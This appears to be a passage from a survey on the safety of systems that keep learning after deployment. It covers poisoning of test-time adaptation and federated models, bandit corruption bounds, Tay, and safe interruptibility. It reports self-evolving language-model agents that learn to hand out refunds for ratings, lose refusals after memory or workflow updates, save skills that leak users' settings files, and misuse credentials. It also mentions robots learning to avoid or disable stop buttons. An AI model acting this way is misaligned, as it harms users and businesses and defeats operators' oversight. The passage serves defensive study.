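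Nielen and colleagues call this initial bias the root cause of collapse. Their best evidence is that correcting only the bias prevented collapse in their tests. The correction gives each predicted class the same total weight in the update, however many images the network assigns to it. This could cause harm where the classes are unequal. At a clinic where one slide in a hundred shows a tumour, a handful of false tumour predictions would count as much as all the normal slides together. Bias is unlikely to be the only cause of collapse. *REALM* (2023), which studies networks that adapt to one image at a time, names noisy images as a primary cause and also mentions high learning rates and mixed conditions.

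Confidence rises as a network collapses, so an operator who monitors only confidence would think it was steadily improving. The drifting controllers described earlier had the same problem, because their tracking error shrank as their parameters got worse.

### Filtering, resetting and averaging

The most common remedy is to filter out images that produce high-entropy predictions, so that the network learns only from fairly confident ones. Another is to reset the network to its original weights occasionally. A third is to mix the original weights back in after each update. This works like leakage, the remedy for parameter drift, except that it pulls the weights towards their trained values instead of zero.

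Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared these remedies on long streams of photographs in which one kind of distortion slowly gives way to another. The network had to choose among 1,000 classes. The table shows its accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
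| Filtering | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| Filtering and fixed resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| Weight averaging | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| Weight averaging and fixed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| Weight averaging and adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

On the hard stream, filtering alone left the network worse than if it had never adapted. This kind of filter cannot remove the confident mistakes that drive the collapse. Weight averaging was much more effective. It prevented damage and also let the network use information from the stream.

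Lim and colleagues' own method, in the last row, resets when the average prediction for a batch becomes more concentrated on a few classes than it has been recently. It resets the layers nearest the output first, because label errors tend to corrupt those first, and it resets more layers when the concentration is worse. Both the timing and the partial reset matter. In a test on part of the benchmark, accuracy on the hard stream fell from 21.4% to 17.2% with a fixed schedule, and to 16.0% when every reset covered all the layers. They chose the method's settings on a small part of the hard stream, which may favour it there, although it also did best on three other benchmarks. Its accuracy of 22% is still far too low for a vehicle to rely on.

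Entropy can also trigger a reset. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) combines filtering with a reset whenever the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously small. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, this method reached only 2.0% on the hard stream. Its successor, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), also regularises the network's internal features to stop them collapsing.

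Han and colleagues instead hide progressively more of each image and require the network to be less certain as more is hidden. With a larger network, Lim and colleagues measured 66.2% for this method on the easy stream, against 54.9% without adaptation. On the hard stream it averaged 11.0%, against 14.8%, and its results varied widely between runs. A method that helps in moderate conditions can therefore do harm in severe ones, when an operator would most want it to work.

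### From fooling one decision to poisoning later ones

An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a network makes a wrong prediction about it. The damage is limited to that image if the network is frozen, but an adapting network also changes in response to the image, which can spoil its predictions for other people's images. Images in the same batch can be affected because normalisation layers compute averages over the whole batch, and later images can be affected through the updated weights.

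Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, provide figures that help to separate these effects. Their attacker cannot see the deployed network but has labelled images similar to those it will receive. The attacker trains a stand-in network on them and prepares altered images that fool the stand-in, in the hope that they will also fool the real one. The tests used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Averaged over the four styles, accuracy was as follows:

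| Share of images attacked | Frozen network | Network adapting with Tent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% |
| Half | 59% | 53% |
| All | 38% | 28% |

When half the images were attacked, the frozen network lost 21 points of accuracy and the adapting one lost 32. About two-thirds of the adapting network's loss would probably have occurred without any learning, because the altered images also fool a frozen network. The adapting network was 5 points more accurate than the frozen one on clean images but 6 points less accurate under attack. On photographs alone, the frozen network fell from 95% to 77% and the adapting one from 96% to 61%.

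Early attacks on test-time adaptation assumed extensive access, and one from 2023 required full knowledge of the model. Many aimed only to lower accuracy or to push a whole class of images towards one label, and operators can notice both effects. For example, if a service suddenly labels far more images as geysers than usual, its operator has reason to investigate.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, study a less noticeable attack, in which the attacker wants the network to give a chosen label only to images that carry a chosen mark, such as a patch on an object or a faint pattern. The attacker knows the network's original weights, which the developer may have published, and can send images to the same service as other users, but does not know the adaptation method or see other users' images.

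On CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of small distorted photographs, between 79% and 96% of the marked images received the chosen label when the attacker supplied half of each batch, compared with about 3% without an attack. The mix of labels for the other images stayed close to normal. The success rate averaged about 60% when the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and was about 38% when the share was usually near 10%.

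The success rates are high, but the setting favors the attacker. The service mixes the attacker's and victims' images in one batch and updates the network on that batch before returning its predictions. Nguyen and Nguyen measure the effect on victims in the same batch, so their results give little evidence of how long the corruption lasts. A drone that adapts only to its own camera would be harder to attack this way, since the attacker would have to control much of the camera's view.

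### Poisoning that spreads between devices

In federated learning, each device updates its own copy of a model, and a server combines the updates without seeing the data. Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, tested federated systems whose devices adapt at test time and include some hostile ones. In their setup, a hostile device sees the shared model and its own data, but not the other devices' data or updates.

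In the main test, five of ten devices were hostile and poisoned half of their own images, or a quarter of the total. With Tent and ordinary averaging, accuracy on the honest devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, which has ten times as many classes, it fell from 68.1% to 55.2%. The honest devices had received no poisoned images, so all the damage came through the shared model.

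A network that never adapted scored about 53% on the honest devices' images from the second set, so the attack removed nearly all of the benefit of adaptation. Even when no device was hostile, devices that adapted alone scored 68.6% on the same set, slightly more than those that shared. Developers should check that sharing improves accuracy before they accept its risk.

When the batch size was cut from 200 images to 10, average accuracy on clean images fell from 78.2% to 71.1% for the first set and from 63.5% to 47.0% for the second. Each poisoned image has more influence in a small batch, but the devices also exchanged updates 20 times as often, so the experiment does not show which change caused the drop.

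### Defences and informed attackers

Filtering by entropy doesn't stop Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, because the attacker's images have lower entropy than ordinary ones. Two of the adaptation methods they attacked include such filters, but the attack's success rate against those methods was between 80% and 96%.

Another defence replaces the averages in the normalisation layers with medians, which a few extreme values cannot move far. The attack still succeeded 72% to 84% of the time. This was a demanding test, because a median stops offering protection once an attacker controls half of the values.

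Averaging the weights over time was the most effective defence in these tests and cut the attack's success rate to about 13%. Nguyen and Nguyen then made a simple change to how they prepared the attacker's images, without designing it around the defence, and the rate rose to about 41%. Averaging still helps, since that is less than half the rate against an undefended network, but the 13% figure alone would have overstated the protection.

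Koziak and Guo propose a defence called SAFER. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image, blurring or filtering each one to weaken any hidden pattern. It compares the network's internal features for the original and the copies, discards the version whose features match the others least and combines the remaining predictions. The adaptation method then learns from the combined prediction. On PACS, accuracy with Tent was 85% on clean images, 81% when half the images were attacked and 80% when all were.

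Much of that benefit comes from weakening the hidden pattern. Compressing each image as an ordinary JPEG gave 80% when half the images were attacked and 76% when all were. JPEG compression needs one pass through the network per image, while SAFER needs five.

Neither result involves an attacker who prepared for the defence. Koziak and Guo tested one in their supplement, using the paintings from PACS. The attacker knew about the random alterations and chose changes that would survive them. Accuracy with SAFER fell to between 13% and 18%, and to between 6% and 9% when the attacker used more computation. They report a starting accuracy of 80% to 84%, which is closer to SAFER's accuracy on clean paintings than to the 73% it achieved under the ordinary attack, but the drop is large from either baseline. This attacker also targeted the defended network directly instead of a stand-in, so the test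 combines greater knowledge of the defence with greater access.

Koziak and Guo call this a negative result and limit their claims to attackers who work from a substitute for the real model. An operator who publishes both the model and the defence should expect performance closer to the lower figures.

### Corruption budgets

A learner that receives a score after each action is in a better position, because accurate scores can correct its mistakes. Theorists study the simplest version of this problem as a bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees a reward only for the option it chose. To model an attack, they let an adversary change the rewards the learner sees by up to a total of C, the corruption budget, over the whole run. They study how the learner's regret, measured in true rewards, depends on C.

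An attacker who changes only a few results can do great damage to a learner that commits early to one option. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes, one that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 80%. It tries each route 100 times, then uses whichever did better for its next 9,800 deliveries. It would normally record about 90 successes on the first route and 80 on the second. If an attacker makes 11 of the first route's successes look like failures, the robot chooses the second route and loses about 980 more deliveries than it would have on the first.

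Learners that continue to explore can also be vulnerable. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) proved that an attacker who alters rewards can make two standard algorithms choose a bad option on almost every round. The total change in the rewards grows only as log T, where T is the number of rounds. The algorithms soon try the better options only rarely, so the attacker seldom has to falsify those options' rewards.

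*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents an algorithm that resists such corruption. It runs several copies of a learner and picks one at random on each round, using some copies far less often than others. A copy used once in a hundred rounds receives, on average, a hundredth of the corruption. If the corruption budget is 100, that copy receives about 1, which is too little to mislead it for long. When it rules out an option, the copies used more often must do the same.

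The drawback is that the slow copy takes a hundred times as long to gather its evidence. The regret is therefore roughly C times what it would be without an attack, apart from logarithmic factors. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) gave an algorithm whose regret with K options is about K·C plus roughly the usual amount, so the attack adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

No algorithm can remove the dependence on C. Suppose that one route always succeeds and the other always fails, and that the attacker reports a failure after each of the first C deliveries, whatever happened. The learner cannot tell from these reports which route is the good one. If it takes one route n times during those C deliveries, it loses n deliveries if that route is the bad one and C − n if the other is, so in at least one of the two cases it loses C/2 or more.

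Reinforcement learning is harder to protect because each action also affects the learner's next state, and the adversary may corrupt these transitions as well as the rewards. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2022) nevertheless achieves regret of order √T + C for problems with finitely many states and actions, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. The learner doesn't need to know C in advance.

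These results are strong when corruption is rare. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so a corruption budget of 1,000 adds about as much regret as ordinary learning. But an attacker who corrupts 1% of the rounds has a budget of 10,000, and that budget grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret approaches zero.

### Resisting attack and tracking change

The same difficulty arises when a learner estimates a single number, such as the weight of a drone's payload. Suppose the estimate m follows the rule

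m ← m + 0.1·(y − m)

where y is the latest reading. If m is 1 and an attacker sends one false reading of 100, the error is 99 and the estimate jumps by 9.9. Even if all later readings are exactly 1, it needs 22 of them to get back within 1 of the truth.

Clipping, an obvious defence, treats every error larger than 1 as if it were 1. The same false reading then moves the estimate by only 0.1. Clipping also works well when false readings are mixed with honest ones. If 10% of the readings are false and as high as the attacker likes, and the rest are exactly 1, the estimate settles about 0.11 too high, where the upward and downward corrections balance. Without clipping, false readings of 100 would make it settle about 9.9 too high.

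If the attacker supplies a share p of the readings, the clipped estimate settles about p/(1 − p) from the true value, or 0.67 when p is 40%. When p is half or more, the honest readings can no longer stop the estimate from moving away from the true value.

An attacker who controls the sensor for a series of readings can also corrupt the estimate despite the clip. Fifty false readings, each 1 above the current estimate, raise the estimate by 5. The readings rise gradually from 2 to 6.9, and an alarm set for errors larger than 1 would not go off. At 50 readings a second, the attack takes one second.

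The designer could clip more tightly to slow the attacker, but the learner would then also follow real changes more slowly, because the step size multiplied by the clip limits how far the estimate can move per reading in both cases. If the true value jumps from 1 to 6, the estimate comes within 1 of it after 16 readings without clipping and after 40 with clipping. After 50 readings the clipped estimate is 5.65, close to where the attacker could have moved it in the same time.

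A cleverer rule does not avoid this conflict. Suppose an attacker sends the same readings that a real change from 1 to 6 would produce. The learner receives the same data whether the change is real or faked, so it must give the same estimate, which is wrong by at least 2.5 in one of the two cases. This is the argument behind the lower bound for bandits. Changepoint detection helps a learner adapt faster after a real change, but an attacker who imitates such a change can make it discard good data.

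A designer can use knowledge of how the machine behaves to set an estimator's clip. A battery's capacity does not double in a second, so its estimator can have a tight clip with little drawback. A payload can disappear in an instant, as in the flights with a released load, so its estimator has to allow sudden changes. The quantities that a learner most needs to track quickly are therefore also the easiest for an attacker to falsify convincingly.

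### Trusted sensors and delayed updates

A sensor that the attacker cannot reach can help the software distinguish an attack from a real change. Suppose the drone also has a slow but trusted sensor, accurate to within 0.5, which gives one reading for every 20 from the main sensor. The clipped estimate can move by at most 2 between trusted readings. If the estimate has risen to 3 and the trusted sensor reads about 1, the software can restore the earlier value and stop using the main sensor. If the trusted sensor reads about 6, the change is real, and the software can move the estimate there at once instead of in clipped steps.

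The attacker can still keep the estimate slightly wrong, by an amount within the trusted sensor's margin of error. The two sensors must also fail independently. A second camera adds little protection if both cameras see the same altered road sign.

In test-time adaptation, a small set of labelled images that the operator keeps back can play the role of a trusted sensor. If the adapted network starts to misclassify them, the operator can reset it. This check would catch a general collapse like the one at hospital 5, provided that the labelled images resemble current conditions. It would probably miss the attack that Nguyen and Nguyen describe, because that attack barely changes how the network handles unmarked images, and the operator does not know which mark to test.

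The software can hold a proposed update until a label, an inspection or a second sensor confirms it. A delay without such evidence does not help, because the 50 false readings would still move the estimate just as far, only later. Delay also slows the learner, and in a control loop the added lag can cause instability, as it did with the MIT rule. Twenty readings take 0.4 seconds on the drone, which is long enough to consult another sensor but not a person. An online service can often wait for hours.

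In Nguyen and Nguyen's setting, delaying the weight update by even one batch might help. If the service answered each batch before updating the weights, the attacker's images could no longer affect other users' results in that batch through the update. They could still affect those results through the shared normalisation averages, and results in later batches through the updated weights, so the service would need to protect the averages and weights too.

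### Tay

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the best-known case of users corrupting a system that learns in public. Microsoft aimed it at young adults in the United States and told them it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within hours Tay was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised two days after Tay's launch in a post called *Learning from Tay's Introduction*. He wrote that a group of users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, but did not say what the vulnerability was. He said Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this attack.

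Microsoft has never published an account of how Tay learned. Some of the offensive posts were repetition, because Tay would echo a message if a user asked it to. Repeating a message requires no learning, and a filter on the output could have blocked much of it. The offensive posts that users did not ask Tay to repeat could have come from the public data that Microsoft used to build Tay, from text stored during conversations, or from a model that Microsoft was updating as people talked to it.

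The right remedy depends on where the corruption is. A filter does not repair a poisoned model, and restoring the old weights does not help if the false material is in a store of past conversations, as it can be with today's language-model agents. The public record shows that users made the chatbot Tay post abuse. It does not establish that they changed its model, though accounts of Tay often present it as proof that users retrained a model within hours.

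## What goes wrong when an agent learns from its own rewards and memories?

A learner can go wrong even if its sensors are accurate and nobody attacks it. Its reward may leave out something that matters, or its own actions may produce experience that misleads it. Some of its trials may also do damage it cannot undo.

### Wrong rewards, feedback loops and irreversible trials

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, cite Murphy's program, which learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. More experience would not correct this behaviour, because a paused game never ends in a loss. A fixed program can also pursue a bad objective, but a learner keeps searching for loopholes after the designer has stopped checking.

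Customer ratings are an imperfect reward too. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent built on a language model. The agent stored its past actions with the feedback they received, and consulted relevant cases for each new request. The researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

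The rating accurately recorded the customer's opinion but left out the cost to the company. The agent's own action also created the record that encouraged later refunds, and each of those could add another. This feedback loop requires learning, because an agent without a memory would have handled the next request as before. The test covers one simulated scenario, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

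Irreversible trials are a problem for the usual theory of reinforcement learning, which assumes that the learner can try every action in every state repeatedly. Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase has two actions, one of which takes it over the edge. It picks between them at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the safe one. It falls on 5% of its visits, so it lasts 20 visits on average, and a broken robot cannot use what it learned from the fall. The thrown drone in the first section faced the same problem, which is why its software cut short the test bursts.

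Software trials can also have lasting effects, because restoring a model's earlier weights does not undo what it did on other people's computers. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Human interruptions

An operator with a stop button can prevent some of this damage, but using the button changes what the machine learns. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designer wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot could also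 learn to disable the button.

Whether interruptions have this effect depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next

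Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, each job ends the run, and stepping outside earns no reward. Once the robot is outside, carrying in a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so its estimate for going outside is 0.9, more than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa uses the value of whichever action follows, and half the time that is the shutdown. Its estimate for going outside is therefore 0.45, less than for sorting, so the robot stays inside.

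Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the value of one policy while the robot follows another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that its choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Standard Sarsa is not, but a slightly modified version is. When someone overrides the robot, this version calculates its target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the imposed one.

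Q-learning avoids the bias only if the software treats the shutdown as the robot's own action. If the log instead shows that the robot chose to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning also assigns carrying a value of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The same problem arises with a safety filter, which also overrides the learner's actions.

The proof assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, which rules out the irreversible accidents for which an operator most needs the button. The proof also requires the software to ignore some presses, so that the robot still explores the situations in which people usually stop it. In one version, the software can ignore one press in ten after 100 visits to a state, and one in a hundred after 10,000 visits. That would be unacceptable in an emergency stop, but a button that always works can prevent the robot from learning the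 best policy.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. PPO, the standard algorithm in the forgetting tests described earlier, is one of these methods. Interruptions can bias an agent only while it is learning, because stopping the machine doesn't change a fixed policy.

### Agents that change themselves

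An agent built on a language model can change by storing notes, writing its own tools or training on its own output. Shao and colleagues call such changes misevolution when the results are unintended and harmful.

In one test, a coding agent worked on a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. In another, software spent 20 rounds searching for the sequence of model calls, or workflow, that solved the most programming problems. The researchers then asked both systems for harmful code:

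| What changed | Requests refused, before | Requests refused, after | Harmful code produced, before | Harmful code produced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

These are large losses of safety from training on ordinary programming work, but learning may not fully explain them. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, and the combining step could favour the most detailed answer even when it was the most dangerous. A fixed agent with the same workflow would have the same weakness. Learning contributed because the search selected workflows only for coding success.

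The memory result is also ambiguous, because the memories added coding advice to the agent's prompt, and such advice may lower refusals even if it doesn't come from the agent's own experience. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cites evidence that agents may comply with harmful requests that the same models refuse in a chat. A comparison with advice written by people would show how much the agent's own experience contributed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

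The evidence from further training is clearer, because the model's weights changed while the test stayed the same. Shao and colleagues studied models that set themselves programming tasks and trained on their attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the share of safe answers gradually fell, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to only 62.75%.

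To test self-written tools, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the model to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second was similar but contained a trap, such as an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In nearly half of those cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The main results include no comparison with agents that faced only the second task, so they do not show that reusing tools increased the risk.

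In another test, which involved no learning between tasks, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7% of the time, or 69% when told to check for safety first. Any agent that installs software from the internet could have the same weakness, even if it doesn't learn.

### Comparisons with fixed agents

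Fixed agents can also become less safe within a single long task. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often a model that first refuses a harmful request later carries it out. The rate was 60% for Mistral Large 3 and 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but no more than 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. A study of learning therefore needs to include a fixed agent on the same tasks for comparison.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each sequence began with five ordinary tasks, during which the agent could update its instructions, memory or tools. Five safety tests followed, with learning switched off. The agent that had learned failed 316 of 720 tests, and the fixed agent failed none.

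The zero is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers started with tests that the fixed agent passed, then used software to rewrite the prompts in search of failures that only the learning agent would make. Across all the prompts tried, the learning agent failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the fixed agent 833 times (24%). Only the learning agent failed on 514 prompts, and only the fixed agent failed on 242.

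The eight-point difference is better evidence than 316 against zero, but it may still overstate the effect in ordinary use because the search favoured failures by the learning agent. Learning also raised task completion in the final tests from 35.7% to 47.2%.

Updates to tools led to failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One rewritten tool removed private details only if the agent asked it to, instead of by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning for signs of risk. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. But a faulty tool can do harm even if the agent's reasoning looks harmless, and the monitor caught only 55% of the failures involving tools.

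Some losses of safety do not show up in tests. Suppose two independent safeguards each stop 99% of harmful actions, so only one in 10,000 gets past both. If the agent deletes one safeguard, one in 100 gets through, but a test with 50 harmful attempts would still have a 61% chance of showing no failure. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied this problem in agents that edit their own prompts and rules and keep any edit that improves their test score. In 411 runs, mostly controlled deletions, removing a safeguard added almost no visible harm while another still worked. The loss did cause harm when a weaker model used the same prompts and rules.

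So and colleagues also tested GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser. It kept every safety rule word for word, yet a weaker model misused credentials under two of its three final sets of prompts, so checking that the rules are still present is not enough. They found that operators can preserve the backup protection by barring edits to safety text or by testing the agent with each safeguard switched off in turn. People who edit an agent using only test scores could make the same mistake, but a system that edits itself can repeat it many times without anyone noticing.

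Researchers can also use self-training to try to make a model safer. *SIGMA* (2026), from researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, describes a model that trains on a written specification of good behaviour and grades its own answers. The paper reports that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar situations. This suggests that self-training need not erode safety, but a model that grades itself may reward its own mistakes.

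### Poisoned memory and skills

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory without touching its weights or files. Das and colleagues cite attacks that plant false memories through ordinary interaction alone. The harm may appear much later, in a conversation the attacker takes no part in.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local settings files, which may contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save the script as the standard method. Many tasks later, a new user asks for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends out that user's settings. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

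Their benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates blocks of three malicious tasks with blocks of three related harmless ones, for nine of each, and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the library of saved skills carries over between tasks. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all using the same language model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

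On average, 13.1% of the new session's tasks led to harm. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, so the malicious tasks were the main cause, and learning carried their effects into the new session. In two combinations the researchers studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks accounted for most of the increase in harm.

They compared several defences on one agent, averaging over two learning methods:

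| Defence | New-session tasks with harm | New-session tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Checks for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve, the researchers' own defence, deletes unsafe steps from each new skill and retires skills that later lead to harm. It had the lowest rate of harm, but over just 150 tasks each, it had only one fewer harmful task than SecureClaw, an existing rule-based tool. SecureClaw completed 29 more tasks and looks like the better choice on these figures. Checking skills only for usefulness removed more than half of the harm, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping a tidier skill library.

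A harmful memory can also mislead an agent that never learns. For one test, Shao and colleagues hand-wrote 40 sets of past experiences and gave them to fixed models. In one case, the stored experience led a medical agent to recommend deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, or 51.4% when told to treat the memories only as references. They never did so without the memories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also starts with a prepared memory, and its attacks succeed substantially less often when that memory is removed. These tests measure how much bad memories affect a model, whereas Mao and colleagues test whether an agent will write such memories itself.

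Blocking an agent's harmful action usually does not repair the stored memory or workflow that led to it, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). The agent may therefore attempt the same action again. An operator needs a record of each memory's origin to remove a harmful one and anything the agent derived from it.

### Training with live tools

AI laboratories also face these hazards when they train models by reinforcement learning with live tools. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused such training for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. It restarted a larger run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described a pause of some training environments in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI also published a proposal, *Towards safety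 cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, The Straits Times reports. A model that is no longer learning could do the same damage with the same access, but training can also reinforce the behaviour if it leads to a higher reward. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

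## What have trials on real vehicles and robots shown?

Researchers can rerun a software agent thousands of times, but every trial on a boat or a robot arm takes time and may break the machine. Most published trials are therefore short, and in most of them the developers tested their own system. Developers also use "learning" to describe both machines that learn online and machines that send data to other computers, which retrain the policy and return it later.

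### Boats

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called Learning Introspective Control (LINC) for vehicles that suffer damage or meet conditions their designers did not foresee. DARPA's *LINC* web page describes software that continually compares a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model. If a difference threatens stability, the software changes the control law and informs the operator.

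Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, is developing a system called FALCON with two MIT laboratories for the programme. The company's *Aurora Develops Adaptive Control Architecture for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2023) claims that FALCON also recalculates the vehicle's safe operating limits as conditions change. In a demonstration in late 2025, a 1.5 m uncrewed boat and a 5 m one had to keep a constant position relative to each other, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea. The hazards were wind, a failed thruster and a simulated Venturi effect, in which water speeds up between two hulls and draws them together.

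The operator steered by hand, steered with software that compensated for the hazards (assisted), or set the speed and position and let the software steer (guided). Aurora Flight Sciences published most of these results, and Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* adds the recovery figure for assisted mode:

| Mode | Time in the safe zone | Recovery time after a hazard |
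|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | baseline |
| Assisted | 82% | 34% shorter |
| Guided | 94% | 61% shorter |

Time outside the safe zone fell from 37% to 6%. But Aurora does not report the number of runs or a margin of error, and its baseline is a person steering by hand. An ordinary autopilot with fixed settings might also hold position better than a person, so the demonstration does not show how much of the gain came from learning. Testing the same software with learning switched off would show this.

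ASDNews' *Advancing Adaptive Technology for Better Vehicle Control* reported in 2024 that the team would take part in four demonstrations about six months apart and that Sandia National Laboratories would support the tests. Aurora planned another demonstration for summer 2026, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by early October.

### Tracked vehicles and small cars

*MAGIC-VFM* (2024) gives more detail about the part that a team from Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory played in the programme. In trials at Sandia in 2023, a person drove a tracked robot by joystick while the organisers slowed one of its tracks without warning. The controller adapted four coefficients that describe how commands turn into motion. The robot drove each of four exercises four times. In a narrow, winding lane, the error in forward speed fell by 42% and the error in turning rate by 19%.

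The comparison favours the adaptive system in two ways. The robot drove about 2.5 times slower with that system because the planning software prioritised safety, and speed errors tend to be smaller at low speed. The researchers also measured the adaptive system's error against the motion the planner had chosen, but measured the unassisted robot's error against the joystick command, which could include movements the robot could not make.

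An indoor test with the same robot isolates the effect of learning more clearly. The robot followed a figure-of-eight while software repeatedly cut the speed of its right track by 70%. The position error was 10.2 cm without adaptation and 7.9 cm with it. The error fell to 7.0 cm when the controller also used a neural network that processed camera images of the ground. The team had trained that network on other terrain and did not retrain it.

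The camera helped more on two slopes in JPL's Mars Yard, one of flat rocks and one of loose gravel. Over five runs each, the error was 6.1 cm with the camera and 13.0 cm without. Both controllers adapted, so the comparison measures the benefit of seeing the ground rather than of learning. The team raked the gravel between runs and alternated the controllers, so worn ground is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the camera version started with coefficients from training on 20 minutes of driving on the slopes, while the other started from zero.

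Adaptive controllers can also fail on hardware. In *Neural L1 Adaptive Control of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2024), a small-scale car had to follow a circle at 0.5 and then 1 m/s, with added sensor noise and disturbances. Only the paper's own controller completed the lap. One of the three comparison controllers, an L1 adaptive controller, became unstable. The new controller's developers set up the comparison, so the other three might have completed the lap with better tuning.

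### Aircraft

Decades after the X-15 accident, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural-network controller that adapted in flight to simulated control-surface failures. A later NASA project, Learn-to-Fly, had small aircraft learn their own dynamics in the air. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a flight in which software moved the flaps in response to the aircraft's roll to make the aircraft unstable. The researchers wanted a roll error to double every half second, but they achieved only neutral stability, in which an error neither grows nor fades.

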